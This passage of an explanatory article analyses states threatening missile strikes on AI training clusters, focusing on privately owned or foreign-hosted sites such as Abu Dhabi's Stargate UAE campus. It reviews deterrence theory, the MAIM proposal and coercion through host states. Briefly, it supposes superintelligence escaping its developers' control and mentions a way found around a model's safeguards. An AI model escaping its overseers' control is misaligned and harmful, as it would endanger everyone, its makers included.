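# Threatening Military Force Against AI Computing Owned by Private Firms or Hosted in Third Countries

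## What does it mean to threaten force against AI computing?

Threatening military force against AI computing is a proposed way for a state to stop the development of an AI system it considers dangerous. The state would warn that it will bomb, or otherwise physically disable, the data centers that the development depends on. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea into public debate in 2023, when he wrote that countries should be ready to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on attacks on AI projects. Most versions of the idea involve two governments, usually those of the United States and China, each with a project at home. But private companies own much of the world's AI computing, and they have put some of it in other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates.

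Suppose that an American company rents a cluster, a large group of linked AI chips that can work on a single task, in Abu Dhabi and starts training a new model there. A rival government learns of this from its intelligence services and concludes either that the finished model would give the United States a military lead that nobody could close or that the company will lose control of it. The rival has missiles that can reach the data center, and it considers announcing that it will use them unless the training stops.

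No government is known to have made exactly that threat. The closest event was in March 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. The Intercept (2026) described this as the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history, but Iran was retaliating in a war and was not targeting a training run.

The Abu Dhabi case involves more parties than the usual one. The rival government is the threatener. The Emirates are the host state, because the data center is on their territory, and the United States is the company's home state. A local firm may be the data center's operator, with the American company as its tenant. One of these parties is the addressee, the one whose behavior the threatener wants to change, and it may not be the one that loses a building.

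### Training a model and running it

Training is the computation that produces a model. Over weeks or months, chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its time. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, estimates that the clusters for such runs have more than 100,000 chips, and expects a single run to need up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city. Running the finished model to answer people's requests is called inference. The institute estimates that this takes about half the power of a training facility.

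In most cases, bombing a data center would only delay an AI developer, and the effect depends heavily on whether the model is still being trained. During training, nobody has the finished model, and losing the cluster could set the developer back by months. Once training ends, the developer can copy the model's weights to other data centers, so a missile that hits the original site would destroy expensive equipment but leave the model intact. Even during training, an attack may achieve less than it seems to, because developers save partly trained versions as they go. A company that keeps a recent copy elsewhere can resume from it, provided it can find another cluster of the right size.

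### Deterrence, compellence and belief

Strategists distinguish between deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from starting an action, and compellence, a threat meant to make someone stop or undo an action already under way. "Do not begin a training run above this size" is an example of deterrence, while "Shut down the run in Abu Dhabi by the end of the month" is an example of compellence. The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the word "compellence" in the 1960s, observed that it is harder for both sides. The state making the threat has to set a deadline and act if the target hasn't complied by then, whereas with deterrence it can state its limit and wait. The target of compellence has to back down visibly.

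In AI development, it is hard to tell whether a threat is deterring a company from starting or compelling it to stop. A company orders chips long before it uses them, tests its methods on small models before committing to a large one, and often keeps training a model after releasing it, so the starting point is unclear. A government may believe it is deterring the next training run, while the company, which has already bought chips and begun work, takes the threat as an order to stop. A government that demands a halt also needs some way to verify it, because a data center training a model looks much like one serving customers in satellite images.

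A threat can work by denial, which means convincing the other side that its action will fail, or by punishment, which means convincing it that the action will do it more harm than good even if it succeeds. The threat to bomb a training cluster is mainly denial, because a developer without a cluster gets no model or gets it late. It is also punishment, because whoever paid for the building and the chips would lose them.

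Defenders can use the same two tools. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller considers how a state can keep others from attacking its AI project. It can make an attack look futile by hardening and hiding its facilities, or by building enough spare capacity to survive one. It can also threaten retaliation. Mueller adds reassurance, in which the state shares technology or lets rivals see its work so that they have a reason to prefer the status quo. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops the idea of surviving an attack into a policy, advising the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that an enemy would gain little by striking it. If this is feasible, as Frelinger and Mueller argue,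 it would also weaken the threat against Abu Dhabi, at least where the tenant can move its work elsewhere.

Whether the threat works then depends on its credibility, meaning how far the threatened party believes that the threatener would carry it out if refused. Credibility requires more than having the missiles. The threatened party will ask whether the threatener cares enough about the model to accept the consequences of an attack, including retaliation, and what exactly would trigger one. It also needs some assurance that complying will prevent the attack, since otherwise it has no reason to stop the training run. Denial by force has one advantage over a threat to retaliate, because the attack itself produces the delay the attacker wants and so gives it a motive to follow through.

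Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A government might bomb a cluster because it wrongly expects the model to neutralize its own nuclear weapons. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the danger is greatest in the long period before very powerful AI arrives, when states know little about each other's capabilities and can easily misjudge them.

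### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the three published their proposal in March 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction." Under MAIM, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the AI projects behind them.

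Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. A state close to building one could keep control of it and dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including its makers. They argue that a rival government would find both outcomes so bad that it would interfere rather than wait to see which one occurs. They think interference is fairly easy, because such a project needs huge installations that are hard to hide and harder to protect. Nobody can currently reliably shield an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and putting one deep underground would add years of construction and enormous expense. Since each government can foresee sabotage, it has less reason to try to build superintelligence. Their argument is partly descriptive, since they hold that MAIM is already the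 situation of the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone has announced it.

MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state that launches its missiles can expect to be destroyed in return, and nobody has to act unless someone launches. MAIM is a threat of preventive attack. The rival has to act before the project succeeds, based on its own judgment of how far along the project is, which leaves a lot of room for error.

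Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the means of interference on a five-step escalation ladder. The lowest step is espionage, through which a state finds out what its rival is building. The second is covert sabotage, and the third is cyberattacks that the attacker makes little effort to conceal. The fourth is physical attack on data centers, and the fifth is wider conflict, in which states threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI. They think bombing data centers is probably unnecessary because they expect quieter methods to be enough.

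Summaries of MAIM often omit this important qualification. Even with it, the argument still relies partly on the threat of missile strikes, and relies on it more as companies improve their security. A developer with excellent computer security and loyal staff might withstand everything on the lower steps, and the threat would then depend on whether anyone believed in the fourth step, a missile strike.

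The argument has weak points even when both sides are governments. A state could race ahead safely if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, if it could keep the work secret, or if its rivals thought they might still win and preferred to keep racing. Secrecy looks difficult for a project that draws as much power as a city, but the other two conditions are easier to imagine. James Fearon, a political scientist who also writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disputes the premise that a lead in AI would leave everyone else helpless. He thinks it very unlikely that AI will let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent in a single strike or build a perfect defense against its missiles. If he is right, a nuclear-armed government that falls behind still has its deterrent, and much less reason to start a war over a data center. His argument would not reassure a government that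 mainly fears the developer will lose control of its AI.

In the proposal, the party that makes the bid, receives the threat and backs down is always a state, although Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang know that companies build AI, since two of the three have run technology companies. The summary defines the danger as "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" and the response as "preventive sabotage by rivals", and it describes the parties as "AI superpowers". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to agree on the steps of the ladder and to put large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A government can follow that advice if it decides where the data centers go, but in the Abu Dhabi case a company and its landlord decided.

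### The CNAS report on stopping Chinese AGI

In the summer of 2026 the idea came up again in Washington, this time in planning for a possible Chinese breakthrough. On August 27, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration. Stokes defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that reaches human level on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. He takes no position on whether AGI is coming, but assumes for the analysis that it is imminent or already here and asks what the United States and China would do.

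The executive summary does not mention military strikes. It recommends that Washington use a scenario exercise to work out when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first. It also recommends diplomatic channels with Beijing and better ways to track the inputs that go into AGI.

The headlines were blunter. Typical examples are The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) and Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026). Some readers looked for a mention of strikes, did not find one, and accused the press of inventing it. But press accounts of the full text describe a passage in which Stokes asks the government to study diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options, including strikes on Chinese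 data centers before China has AGI. A French trade site, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. By these accounts, he recommends that Washington examine the option in advance, not that it carry out strikes. At an online event in early September, Stokes said American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

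William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, said that striking data centers because of what China might one day do with them would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Stokes's own summary provides grounds for further objections. He warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe. In that case, a government planning to strike just before its rival succeeds could not tell when to do so. He also argues that AGI would not automatically give a state power, because the state would still have to put it to work at a reasonable cost. The weaker the link between AGI and power, the less a strike is worth.

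Stokes also describes states as the owners of the technology. He considers a phase in which "one state possesses AGI while the other does not". Yet he notes that AGI is a guiding goal for the AI community in Silicon Valley in a way that it so far is not in China. Silicon Valley is not part of the American government.

### Two assumptions

MAIM and the debate over Chinese data centers both assume that one state controls the project. If so, the threatener knows whom to talk to, and the threatened government can order the work to stop. Both also assume that the project is in that state's territory, so an attack would hit the country that refused to give in, and everyone could foresee roughly who would retaliate and why.

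Companies that build abroad undermine the second assumption as well as the first, and they may also be creating more targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. A rival government that threatened a data center in Abu Dhabi would be targeting a building in the Emirates to stop work that an American company had chosen to do there. The Emirati and American governments might have had no part in starting or running that work.

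## Who owns, hosts and controls a frontier training cluster?

The data center in the Abu Dhabi example resembles a real one. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi. It would cover ten square miles and be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt cluster there called Stargate UAE.

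Companies measure AI data centers in watts because the power supply limits how many chips they can run. The Modern War Institute estimates that a finished Stargate UAE would have enough power for one frontier training run. The whole campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the Emirates' current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Nobody can run a site of that size without the host government's cooperation.

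### The parties at Stargate UAE

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna builds the data centers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42. He is the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother, as Reuters notes in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). G42 has its own partners and contracts, but it would be hard to threaten the company without also threatening the government. The American announcement names G42 as the builder but does not identify the landholder.

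G42 pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle plan to operate the cluster together. Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco supplies networking and security equipment, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank backs the project, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI Plan 1 GW Cluster in Abu Dhabi*. It is less clear who will buy the servers, which usually cost more than the building.

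Both governments also expected OpenAI to be the first tenant and eventually to take a fifth of the campus. OpenAI had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in RT en Español's *OpenAI suspende proyecto de servidores de IA* (2026).

Reuters gives a cost of $30 billion for the one-gigawatt cluster, while Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* (2026) gives the same figure for the entire five-gigawatt campus. Reuters is more likely to be right. The Journal's report puts servers and infrastructure at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so $30 billion would fall far short of equipping five gigawatts and may not fully equip one.

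The companies have not published their contracts, so the last column of this table is an inference from each party's role and from governments' ordinary powers over businesses on their territory.

| Party | Role | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati government | Host state | Electricity, permits and access to the site; it could order a shutdown or seize the buildings |
| G42 and Khazna | Developer and landlord | Power and cooling inside the buildings; construction of later phases |
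| OpenAI | Planned tenant and joint operator | Its own training runs, at once; it could also move its work elsewhere or decline to rent |
| Oracle | Joint operator | Servers and cloud services under its management |
| Nvidia | Chip supplier | New chips, repairs and technical support; it says its chips have no remote "kill switch" |
| Cisco | Network supplier | New equipment, updates and support |
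| SoftBank | Financial backer | Its future funding |
| American government | Home state of most of the companies; licenses chip exports | Future chip shipments; it could also order American companies to withdraw |

These powers take effect at very different speeds. OpenAI's engineers could end a training run in minutes and keep the partly trained model. G42 could cut the power just as fast, but that would also cut off anyone else using the building. If Nvidia or SoftBank withdrew, the cluster could keep running for months or years on its existing equipment.

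### American control over the chips

The American government owns none of the campus, but it controls whether Nvidia's advanced chips can go there. Under the 2025 agreement, the Emirates could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. G42's share would be about 100,000 chips a year, roughly the minimum for a frontier cluster by the Modern War Institute's estimate. American companies would presumably operate most of the rest.

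Washington released the chips in stages. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that Nvidia's first large license covered data centers that American companies operate in the Emirates and gave G42 nothing. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. The first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, according to the Emirati ambassador in Washington.

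In July 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) loosened the rules again, so approved recipients in the Emirates no longer need a license for each purchase of AI chips. These recipients include Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned corporations (law firm Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). Eight AI companies headquartered in the United States are also approved (Morrison Foerster, *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*). GDN Online names Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American companies.

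G42 and the cloud company Core42 are the only Emirati businesses on the list. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless the bureau acts, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. If the US government disapproved of how G42 was using its chips, it could let the approval expire.

The rule also covers companies that rent the chips. As the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, a shipment needs no license only if the recipient and all the end users have approval, so G42's own approval is not enough when it rents the chips to another company. The original agreement had already reserved the campus's computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments promised to tighten checks on customers. These terms give the US government a say in who may train a model in Abu Dhabi, even though the building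 and the electricity are Emirati.

### Gulf money in American AI companies

The Emirates also own part of OpenAI, their prospective tenant, through the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls the landlord, also chairs MGX. The fund was one of the lead investors when OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. According to Semafor, MGX also has stakes in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic and in xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

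The investors in the March round together bought at most about 14 percent of OpenAI, and MGX was only one of them. A shareholder that small can't order OpenAI to stop a training run, but it can refuse to invest again, which matters to a company that needs so much capital. In November 2026 Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a further round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

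MGX also owns part of OpenAI's data center business in the United States. According to Jander (2026), OpenAI and SoftBank each hold 40 percent of the original Stargate project, while MGX and Oracle each hold 10 percent. Those shares are separate from the Abu Dhabi buildings, which G42 is financing. But the two investments are part of one deal, since OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* pairs the Abu Dhabi cluster with Emirati investment in Stargate sites in America.

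MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026, according to *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, a Bloomberg report by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues. The report also describes state-backed investors across the Gulf as significant backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. A rival that destroyed an American developer's cluster in the Emirates would damage an Emirati building and could also lower the value of Emirati-held shares in the developer. Those shares could lose value even if the cluster were in Texas.

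### Saudi Arabia's Humain

In Saudi Arabia the state's role is easier to see. Humain, the company at the center of the kingdom's AI plans, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund. Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts of computing by 2030, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, and Fattah and colleagues report longer-term plans for more than six gigawatts. In September 2026 the company was preparing to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, which could give outsiders a share in the data centers.

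Humain depends on American companies for its chips and for some of its customers. Its partnership with Nvidia covers up to 600,000 chips, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, also lists AMD, Qualcomm and Cisco as partners, and xAI as the first customer for a data center of about 500 megawatts. If that goes ahead, xAI, an American AI developer in which an Emirati fund holds a small stake, will be a tenant of Humain, a Saudi state company.

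Washington has approved far fewer chips than the 600,000 Humain wants. Nvidia's first deal with the company, in May 2025, was for 18,000 GB300s, and the Commerce Department later raised the ceiling to 35,000, about 6 percent of what Humain wants (Phenomenal World, 2026). The looser export rule of July 2026 applies only to the Emirates.

American companies are also expanding in Saudi Arabia under their own names. Amazon has committed $5.3 billion to an AI hub in Riyadh and plans to offer up to 50 megawatts in a new Saudi "AI Zone" by 2028. Microsoft said its Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November 2026. These projects are much smaller than the headline ones, but the American company has more control over them. In Humain's projects, the Saudi state is a party to the lease, so a government that wanted to stop a training run would have to deal with it.

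### What exists in the Gulf, and what it does

The Middle East Institute and CSIS both count a combined 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing announced by the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Very little of that was ready by the end of 2026. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that in early December Khazna finished the two buildings that will house the Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the planned five gigawatts.

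A cluster still needs work after its building is finished. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site was only entering its commissioning phase, so engineers were just beginning to test the equipment before putting it into service. There was no public sign that any customer had started work there. The project had reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for this first phase, and the later phases may go to other sites because Emirati officials are redesigning the campus.

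American cloud companies already run AI chips in the Gulf, mainly to serve customers. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates and used them to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It has committed $15.2 billion to the country, but its newer projects there and xAI's Saudi data center were still under construction around April 2026, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*.

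The Abu Dhabi campus may end up mostly serving customers as well. The Commerce Department promoted it as a place from which American companies could reach nearly half the world's population with little delay. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first gigawatt would be enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Brookings explains that being close to users helps with inference, whereas a training run can take place almost anywhere. For training, the Gulf's attractions are cheap energy, quick permits and wealthy investors.

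Training could still take place in Abu Dhabi. The GB300 systems that Nvidia is supplying can train models as well as run them, and OpenAI describes Stargate as a way to build "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world."

No frontier training run is publicly known to have taken place in the Gulf. The Emirates have developed their own models, including the Falcon series from a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, but none was among the most capable of its time. For now, a threat to bomb a frontier run in Abu Dhabi concerns a run that might take place there later. Attacking the computing in the Gulf that already serves customers would do little to stop the training of a new model.

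### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

Better evidence of training abroad comes from Chinese companies. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China but have allowed Chinese companies to rent them in other countries. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, using computing leased from foreign owners. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, was an exception and trained in China, having stockpiled Nvidia chips before the controls tightened.

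Some of this work is easy to move. The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, carrying 80 terabytes of training data in total. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, and the engineers planned to train a model there and take it home. Such servers usually have eight chips each, which would make about 2,400 chips. That is far too few for a frontier training run, according to the Modern War Institute's estimate.

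The Journal also reported in 2025 on about 2,300 newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia. A California supplier sold servers containing the chips to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat, which had arranged for INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, to be the customer. In March 2026 the newspaper reported a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. That is still only about a third of the number the institute expects a frontier cluster to have, although a developer can train a strong model with fewer chips if it has better methods or more time.

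In these cases the tenant is Chinese, the host state is Malaysia or Indonesia, and the chips are American. If Washington decided to threaten a Chinese training run, as the debate over the CNAS report imagined, the run might be in a Malaysian company's building, and the Malaysian government might not know about it. Instead of threatening force, Washington could press the owner to cancel the lease or refuse to let the owner buy more chips. Beijing has no comparable control over the supply of American chips to Abu Dhabi.

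The Chinese cases are also smaller and less visible than the Gulf projects. G42 and OpenAI announced their cluster with the support of two presidents, and a rival can find it on a map. If a Chinese developer rents a few thousand chips through a local company, a rival's intelligence services would have to identify the tenant and the computing job as well as the building.

### Where the world's AI computing is

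Most known AI computing is still in the United States. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 large AI clusters for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the clusters' combined computing performance, China had about 15 percent, and all other countries together had roughly 10 percent.

These figures are rough because the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing, and Chinese owners in particular may not disclose what they have. It also predates the Gulf agreements of May 2025 and the construction since, so the shares may have changed. The 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would not change them much. Several finished gigawatts would change them more, though American companies are also building at home.

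A country can host AI computing and have little control over it. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centers specialized for AI, and that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations used for AI work. Pilz and colleagues found that ownership had shifted from the public to the private sector, with companies' share of the computing performance in their dataset rising from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025.

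Private ownership therefore complicates MAIM more often than foreign hosting does, which in the Gulf is still mostly planned. When a company builds abroad, a second government becomes involved, sometimes as both landlord and shareholder.

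## Whom does the threat address, and who could comply?

When a state runs an AI project on its own soil, a threat against the project is addressed to that state, because it decides whether the work continues. The state also owns the data center that an attack would destroy, and its people would suffer the harm, from deaths at the site to power cuts and lost services. Its leaders can weigh these losses against what they hope to gain from the project, and if they give in, the work stops.

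In the Abu Dhabi example, the American tenant decides whether to train a model, while a local landlord owns the building. The site's staff would be in the most danger, and customers across the region could lose services that run in the same halls. This division of roles matters more for punishment than for denial. Destroying the cluster would stop it from training models regardless of who owned it, but punishment works only on someone who minds the loss, and much of the destroyed property would belong to the landlord.

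Threats against assets unrelated to AI, at the top of the MAIM ladder, would separate the roles even further. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such threats could deter a project long before it starts running. If a government runs the project, the threat might be against its ports or military bases. If a company runs it, the threatening state would have to find something else the company values, or threaten the property of a government that never ordered the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. In Abu Dhabi, the landlord and the Emirati government could let inspectors into the building, but only the tenant could show them what its software was doing.

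### Delaney's three steps

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces MAIM to three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true. Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead in developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) and that China makes the threat.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
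2. China will therefore attack American AI development, by cyberattack, sabotage or missile, and delay it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the probabilities of the three claims gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Only the third claim is about compliance, so the product of the first two, 42 percent, is the chance that China delays American AI whether or not anyone in the United States agrees to stop.

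Delaney acknowledges that he treats each country as a single actor. He considers this somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. He keeps the simplification because he expects the US government to take a more active role once China starts attacking. All three steps change if the countries are not treated as single actors.

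Private ownership reduces China's fear of American domination only if Beijing thinks the company could withhold its model from the US government. Even then, China could still fear that the developer will lose control of the model.

In the second step, Delaney expects fear of escalation to hold China back, especially from missile strikes on American soil. China might fear American retaliation less if it struck a cluster in the Emirates, although it would also be attacking the Emirates. Delaney notes that an AI project has no definite point at which it becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack, and that a country could enlarge its training runs little by little. Having several companies at different stages would make it harder to decide when to attack, because China would also have to decide which one had gone too far.

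The third step splits in two, since the American government has to decide to back down and then make the company stop. If the government could make the company stop 80 percent of the time, the third probability would fall from 60 to 48 percent, and the total would fall to about 20 percent. But a company might also give in when its government would not. If that happened in a fifth of the cases where Washington refused, and Washington could always enforce its own decision, the third probability would rise from 60 to 68 percent, and the total would rise to about 29 percent. The 80 percent and the one-fifth are invented, but the example shows that private ownership could make MAIM more or less likely to work, depending on whether the company or its government is easier to frighten.

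### What compliance requires

Schelling's account of compellence is a good test of who could comply with a threat. He explains in *The Art of Commitment* that a state that wants someone to act must specify what they have to do, how much and by when. "Stop the training run in Abu Dhabi by June 30" meets that standard, but "Stop building dangerous AI" doesn't, because the developer and the threatener may disagree about which AI is dangerous.

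The addressee also has to be able to comply in time. Schelling points out that a deadline can be too short to meet, or so long that compliance is unnecessary. His example of a badly designed threat is to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. Giving the Emirates two days to stop a training run might also leave too little time if officials first had to find out which tenant was running it.

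Finally, the addressee needs assurance that complying will end the threat and not lead to further demands. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a state takes to make its threat more severe and believable also make its promise of restraint less believable. For example, moving missile launchers within range of Abu Dhabi would strengthen a threat to strike the city but weaken a promise not to strike if the addressee complies.

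A coercer who wants to stop a training run also has to keep the developer from resuming it. Schelling thinks a demand for lasting good behavior requires a pledge, a hostage or a threat that the coercer can repeat. An intact cluster serves as a kind of hostage, and the coercer loses that leverage by destroying it. Bombing the cluster would end the run there without anyone's cooperation, but it would not make the developer delete its saved copies of the model or promise not to train it elsewhere.

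### The developer and the operator

The developer can comply most easily, because it knows which computing job the threatener means and can halt it at once. It is much less able to give or receive assurances. The threatener would have to trust a private company not to resume the work at another site, or else get access to its systems. The company also can't control other tenants on the campus, and if it stopped but one of them carried on, the threatener might still have a reason to attack.

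A company also has little to bargain with. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to back down if China limited its own AI development in return. Only a government could negotiate that exchange, so a developer that stopped by itself would give up its lead and gain only safety from attack. The US government might also object to an American company taking orders from a foreign military.

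An operator that isn't also the tenant is less able to comply. It can switch off the servers, but it may not know what its customer is computing, in which case it could comply only by cutting the customer off completely. It may have the strongest motive to do so if it owns the machines. But it can end the work in only one building, because it can't stop the customer from renting machines elsewhere.

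### Pressing the host state

The Emirati government has more authority over the site than any company, so a threatener might instead demand that the government shut down the run. This would be triangular coercion, in which a state threatens a host state to make it restrain a private or non-state actor on its territory. South Asian Voices gives the example of President Bush's attempt, after the September 11, 2001, attacks, to make the Taliban government in Afghanistan crack down on al-Qaeda.

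Sobelman (2023), in *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations*, uses the term more broadly, for any case in which a state with little direct leverage over its target coerces a third party that has more. The third party must have real leverage, and the target must be vulnerable to it. Sobelman contrasts the Soviet Union's success in forcing the United States to coerce Israel in 1973 with Israel's failure in the 1990s to make Lebanon rein in the armed group Hezbollah. By this definition, threatening Washington so that it restrains OpenAI would also be triangular coercion.

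The most detailed evidence on host states comes from *Triadic Coercion* (2018), by the political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili, who use the title as their term for the same strategy. They studied seventy years of Israeli pressure on neighboring governments to stop armed groups from attacking Israel. They found that pressure on a weak host fails, however powerful the coercer is, because the host can't control the group, even though one would normally expect a state to have more success against a weak opponent. They write in the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* that only regimes with both cohesion and capacity could decide that their own interest required restraining such groups, and then do so.

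Both outcomes occurred in Egypt. In the early 1950s, its governments wanted to prevent Palestinian raids on Israel from Gaza but lacked both the policing power and the authority over society there to do so, and Israeli reprisals achieved nothing. After the Suez War of 1956, President Nasser had a much stronger regime and knew he couldn't win a war with Israel, and his government took effective steps to stop the raids.

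In 2006 Israel bombed Lebanon and demanded that its government take responsibility for Hezbollah. An Israeli minister asked Dan Halutz, the chief of staff, whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, and Halutz reportedly replied that this was not his business. Pearlman and Atzili also write that Nabih Berri, the speaker of the Lebanese parliament, reportedly sent Israel a secret promise to stay neutral if it left his Amal movement alone, but Israel attacked Amal anyway. An Emirati official who wanted to save the data center by expelling a tenant would need some reason to believe that doing so would prevent an attack.

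A data-center host only partly resembles these cases. It needs far less capacity to comply, because an AI company has no fighters and depends on the host for enormous amounts of electricity. Schelling observes that landlords who want a tenant to leave rarely use force, since turning off the water and power works just as well, though more slowly. Cutting the power to a training cluster would stop it immediately, and even a government that couldn't disarm a militia could probably do so.

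By Pearlman and Atzili's measure, the Emirates also look like a strong host. The national security adviser controls the landlord, so the country's leaders could presumably decide quickly. But while the governments in Cairo had wanted the raids to stop, the Emirati government invited the American companies and has invested in their success. The uncertainty is therefore more about how much danger it would accept before complying than about whether it could comply.

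The threatener would also gain less from compliance. Raiders from Gaza needed Egyptian-controlled land beside the Israeli border, so closing that border mattered a lot. But a developer can train its model in any country with enough chips and power, so shutting down the site in Abu Dhabi might only delay the training.

In *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion*, Lieberman raises the objection that a state that has to go through a third party reveals that it lacks the means or the resolve to coerce its real target. The threatener in the Abu Dhabi example has the means, since its missiles can reach the cluster. Its resolve is more doubtful. Sobelman cites Robert Harkavy, who wrote in 1998 about weaker powers that can't deter a strong, distant state and so threaten a smaller one nearby. If a rival of the United States threatened the Emirates over an American company's work, Washington might well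 conclude that the rival was afraid to threaten the United States.

### What a home state can do without force

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it can make a company withdraw an AI model. On June 12 it sent a letter ordering Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and didn't explain the security concern in detail, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic obeyed the order, though it disagreed with it.

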